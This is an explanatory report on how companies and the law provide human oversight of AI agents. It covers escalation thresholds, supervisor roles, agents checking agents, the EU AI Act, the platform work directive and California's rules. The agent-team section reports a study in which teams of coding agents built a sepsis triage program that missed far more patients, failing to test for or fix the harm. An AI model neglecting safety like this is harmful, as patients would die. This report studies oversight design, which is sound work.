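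Escalation thresholds direct people's time to the cases that seem to need it. This works only if the agent or its monitoring software can recognize those cases. Nobody looks at the ones it misses. The threshold also determines how many people the company needs, although an engineer may set it without thinking about staffing. At 1,000 cases a day and 12 minutes per escalation, a threshold that sends 10% of cases to people creates 20 hours of work a day, which four people can do if each has six hours for it. If a more cautious threshold sends them 15%, the work rises to 30 hours, and the same four people fall six hours further behind every day.

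### Dedicated and mixed supervisors

A company that creates a supervisor's job has to set the salary, hours and authority, which meets much of what the second test requires. A dedicated supervisor who sees many failures can also learn to recognize patterns that an occasional user would miss. But someone who only supervises gets little practice at the underlying work.

Combining supervision with ordinary cases keeps people in practice, and at Taobao it slightly improved service for the supervisors' other customers. But the two tasks compete for time, and supervision will be neglected if the employer measures only the ordinary work. The simplest way to prevent this is to reserve hours for supervision and reduce the other targets to match. Rotating staff between the two tasks could achieve something similar without asking anyone to do both at once.

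### Agents that check agents

Having other agents do the checking would avoid most of these staffing problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how safely agents behave when they share a job. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

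The agents could not meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one they gave up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, made up of a manager that divided the work and eight coding agents. All nine ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and no more than about five with the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company can't predict a team's behavior from that of one agent, or from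 the team's results on a different task.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts and were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they did. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviors, the gap shrank by 84% and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

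Most of the obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. These included having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to focus on safety, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped much more. In the sepsis task, a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable remedy overall.

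All of the agents ran on Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently. The safety lead was also an agent, so the experiment doesn't show that naming a person would work as well. It does give reason to doubt that adding reviewing agents will make a team safer, which matters for the proposal to end human code review. No agent could make the two goals compatible. In a real hospital, somebody with authority over the budget would have to choose between spending more and missing patients, so a team of agents needs a way to bring such conflicts to a named person.

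### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight directly, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 sets design requirements for providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, and Article 26 sets rules for deployers, the organizations that use the system.

Under Article 14, as the European Commission publishes it, a provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

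- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

On paper this covers all four of Passi and Singh's conditions, but the provider has to meet the requirements only "as appropriate and proportionate", so much depends on how regulators and courts read that phrase. The duty on automation bias looks weakest, because people can know about the bias and still succumb to it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Only the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer gets,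 even if the provider's manual warns about overreliance.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Before using a high-risk system on workers, an employer must tell them and their representatives.

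Article 26 therefore passes part of the second test. It requires trained people with authority, but sets no minimum for time per case, staffing or pay. It also leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. For example, a bank might give one trained employee the power to override an agent's loan decisions, then send her 720 of them in a six-hour day, or one every 30 seconds. A regulator could argue that she lacks "necessary support", or that nobody can oversee the system effectively at that speed, but the text doesn't settle whether the bank complies.

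Article 14 sets a minimum number of human reviewers in one situation. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

Companies may also treat the duty to staff oversight as a formality. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that assume an organizational chart proves they have assigned oversight. A chart shows who holds the job, but not whether that person has the training or time to do it.

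### Which agents the Act covers

None of these duties applies yet. The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the part that contains both articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

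*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready, and it covers quality management. Providers therefore have no standard for oversight and little official guidance on what makes it effective.

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarizes the annex as eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Some systems in these areas are exempt from the rules because they pose no significant risk, for instance if they perform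 only a narrow procedural task.

Ordinary coding and customer service agents fall outside these rules, however little supervision they get, because adding a button to a shopping app or answering questions about a late parcel is not a listed use. Coverage depends more on the use than on the technology. The IAPP article contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants, route insurance claims or assess creditworthiness. A bank's agent that explains card fees could therefore come under the rules once it decides who gets a loan.

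Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk systems, includes those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If a company uses AI to score how well its developers review an agent's code, the scoring system may be high-risk even though the coding agent is not.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider markets it for a broad range of purposes and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. A company that uses a customer service agent to screen job applicants could take on the provider's duties. It could not avoid the rules by dividing the screening among several agents, because the draft assesses linked agents as a whole,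 as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The guidelines will not be binding, even after the Commission adopts a final version.

Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly after a cutoff date, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how this will work for agents, since a company may replace an agent's underlying model several times a year.

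Two lighter duties apply to ordinary agents. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that the duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August 2026. Companies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas before the amendment they had to ensure that staff understood it well enough. Neither duty requires anyone to be available when an agent fails.

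### Rules on staffing and workload

The EU's 2024 directive on platform work goes further on the second test. It covers companies that manage drivers, couriers and other workers through an app, and member states had to write it into national law by December 2, 2026. These companies must have enough people to oversee automated decisions about their workers. The overseers need the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Under Article 26, by contrast, a person may have formal authority but good reason to fear using it.

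The directive still does not set a ratio of staff to decisions, and it protects people managed by software rather than a company's customers. It would apply to a program that suspends a driver's account, but not to an agent that answers a passenger's complaint.

Workers can negotiate further protections. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps a clause that allows member state laws and collective agreements that are more favorable to workers. A union could use this clause to seek a maximum number of simultaneous chats per supervisor, a minimum time for each review, or paid practice without the agent. In the United States, Senator Markey's office found no federal standard for remote staff who advise driverless cars that covers even network delay, which is much easier to measure than workload.

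In 2025 California's privacy agency adopted rules for businesses that use technology to make decisions without human involvement about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. As adopted, the rules require businesses already using such technology to comply by January 2027.

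This definition requires more than a person's presence, so someone who approves every decision unread would not qualify. But it also gives businesses a reason to add a reviewer, because California's rules don't cover decisions with real human involvement. Addleshaw Goddard notes that in the EU, human involvement doesn't change whether a system is high-risk. The European rules require good human review instead of exempting businesses that have it. Both approaches depend on someone checking what the reviewers actually do, and neither covers routine coding or customer service.

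### Whether the law should rely on human oversight

Some critics think rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He argued that requiring human oversight therefore makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

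Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review both, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

People who defend human oversight often accept much of Green's first objection. Mitchell and colleagues cite him when they criticize governance frameworks for including little about whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements, but they still consider oversight essential. Agents are meant to handle tasks that nobody specified in advance, so tests before deployment can't cover every failure, and someone has to judge the agents' actions as they happen. Passi and Singh also expect that better agents will fail less often but never stop failing. Herrmann adds that strict human oversight can let an organization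 benefit from AI that is not reliable enough to work alone.

These are good arguments for having some safeguard while an agent runs, but they don't show that the safeguard must be a person, or that a person who lacks the time and information will be an effective one. Herrmann's argument also illustrates Green's concern, since a company might deploy an unreliable system because it trusts oversight that turns out not to work.

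The effect of an oversight requirement depends on what a company would do without it. If the company would deploy the agent anyway, even a poor reviewer catches some errors, as some of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. If the company would otherwise not deploy it, the same reviewer may make things worse by giving the company false confidence. Green's second objection is therefore strongest for high-stakes decisions that an agency would hesitate to automate fully, and weaker for routine work, which companies already delegate without a legal requirement to supervise it.

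Green wrote about governments, and private companies are unlikely to seek public approval for a coding agent, but they could more easily meet his demand for evidence. A company could test its reviewers with planted errors under their normal caseload before relying on them. Regulators could ask for the same evidence under Article 14, since a provider that claims people can oversee its system effectively should be able to show that they do.

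### The designs compared

No single design passes both tests, but some make up for others' weaknesses. For example, audits can reveal errors that an escalation threshold missed.

| Design | Knowledge and observation | Control and timely intervention | Who does the work, and on what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Poor, because each prompt shows one action with little context | Good if the person reads the prompt, since the agent waits | The agent's user, usually with no time set aside |
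| Sampled audits | Good if auditors examine the method as well as the result | Too late for the case in the sample, but can stop a recurring error | Easy to schedule and budget, but needs people who know the work |
| Escalation thresholds | Good only if the handover explains what the agent did; people never see the cases it keeps | Timely if the trigger works | The threshold sets the workload, so staffing has to change with it |
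| Dedicated supervisors | Good for spotting patterns, but practical skill may fade | Good if they have authority to stop the agent | A named job with its own hours and pay |
| Mixed roles | Good, because supervisors keep doing ordinary cases | May come late when other work is urgent | Existing staff, who need reserved time and pay for difficult cases |
| Agents that check agents | Can cover every step, but may share the same blind spots | Fast, and more reliable when one agent has authority over the whole system | Nobody, unless the company names a person to settle conflicts and answer for the result |
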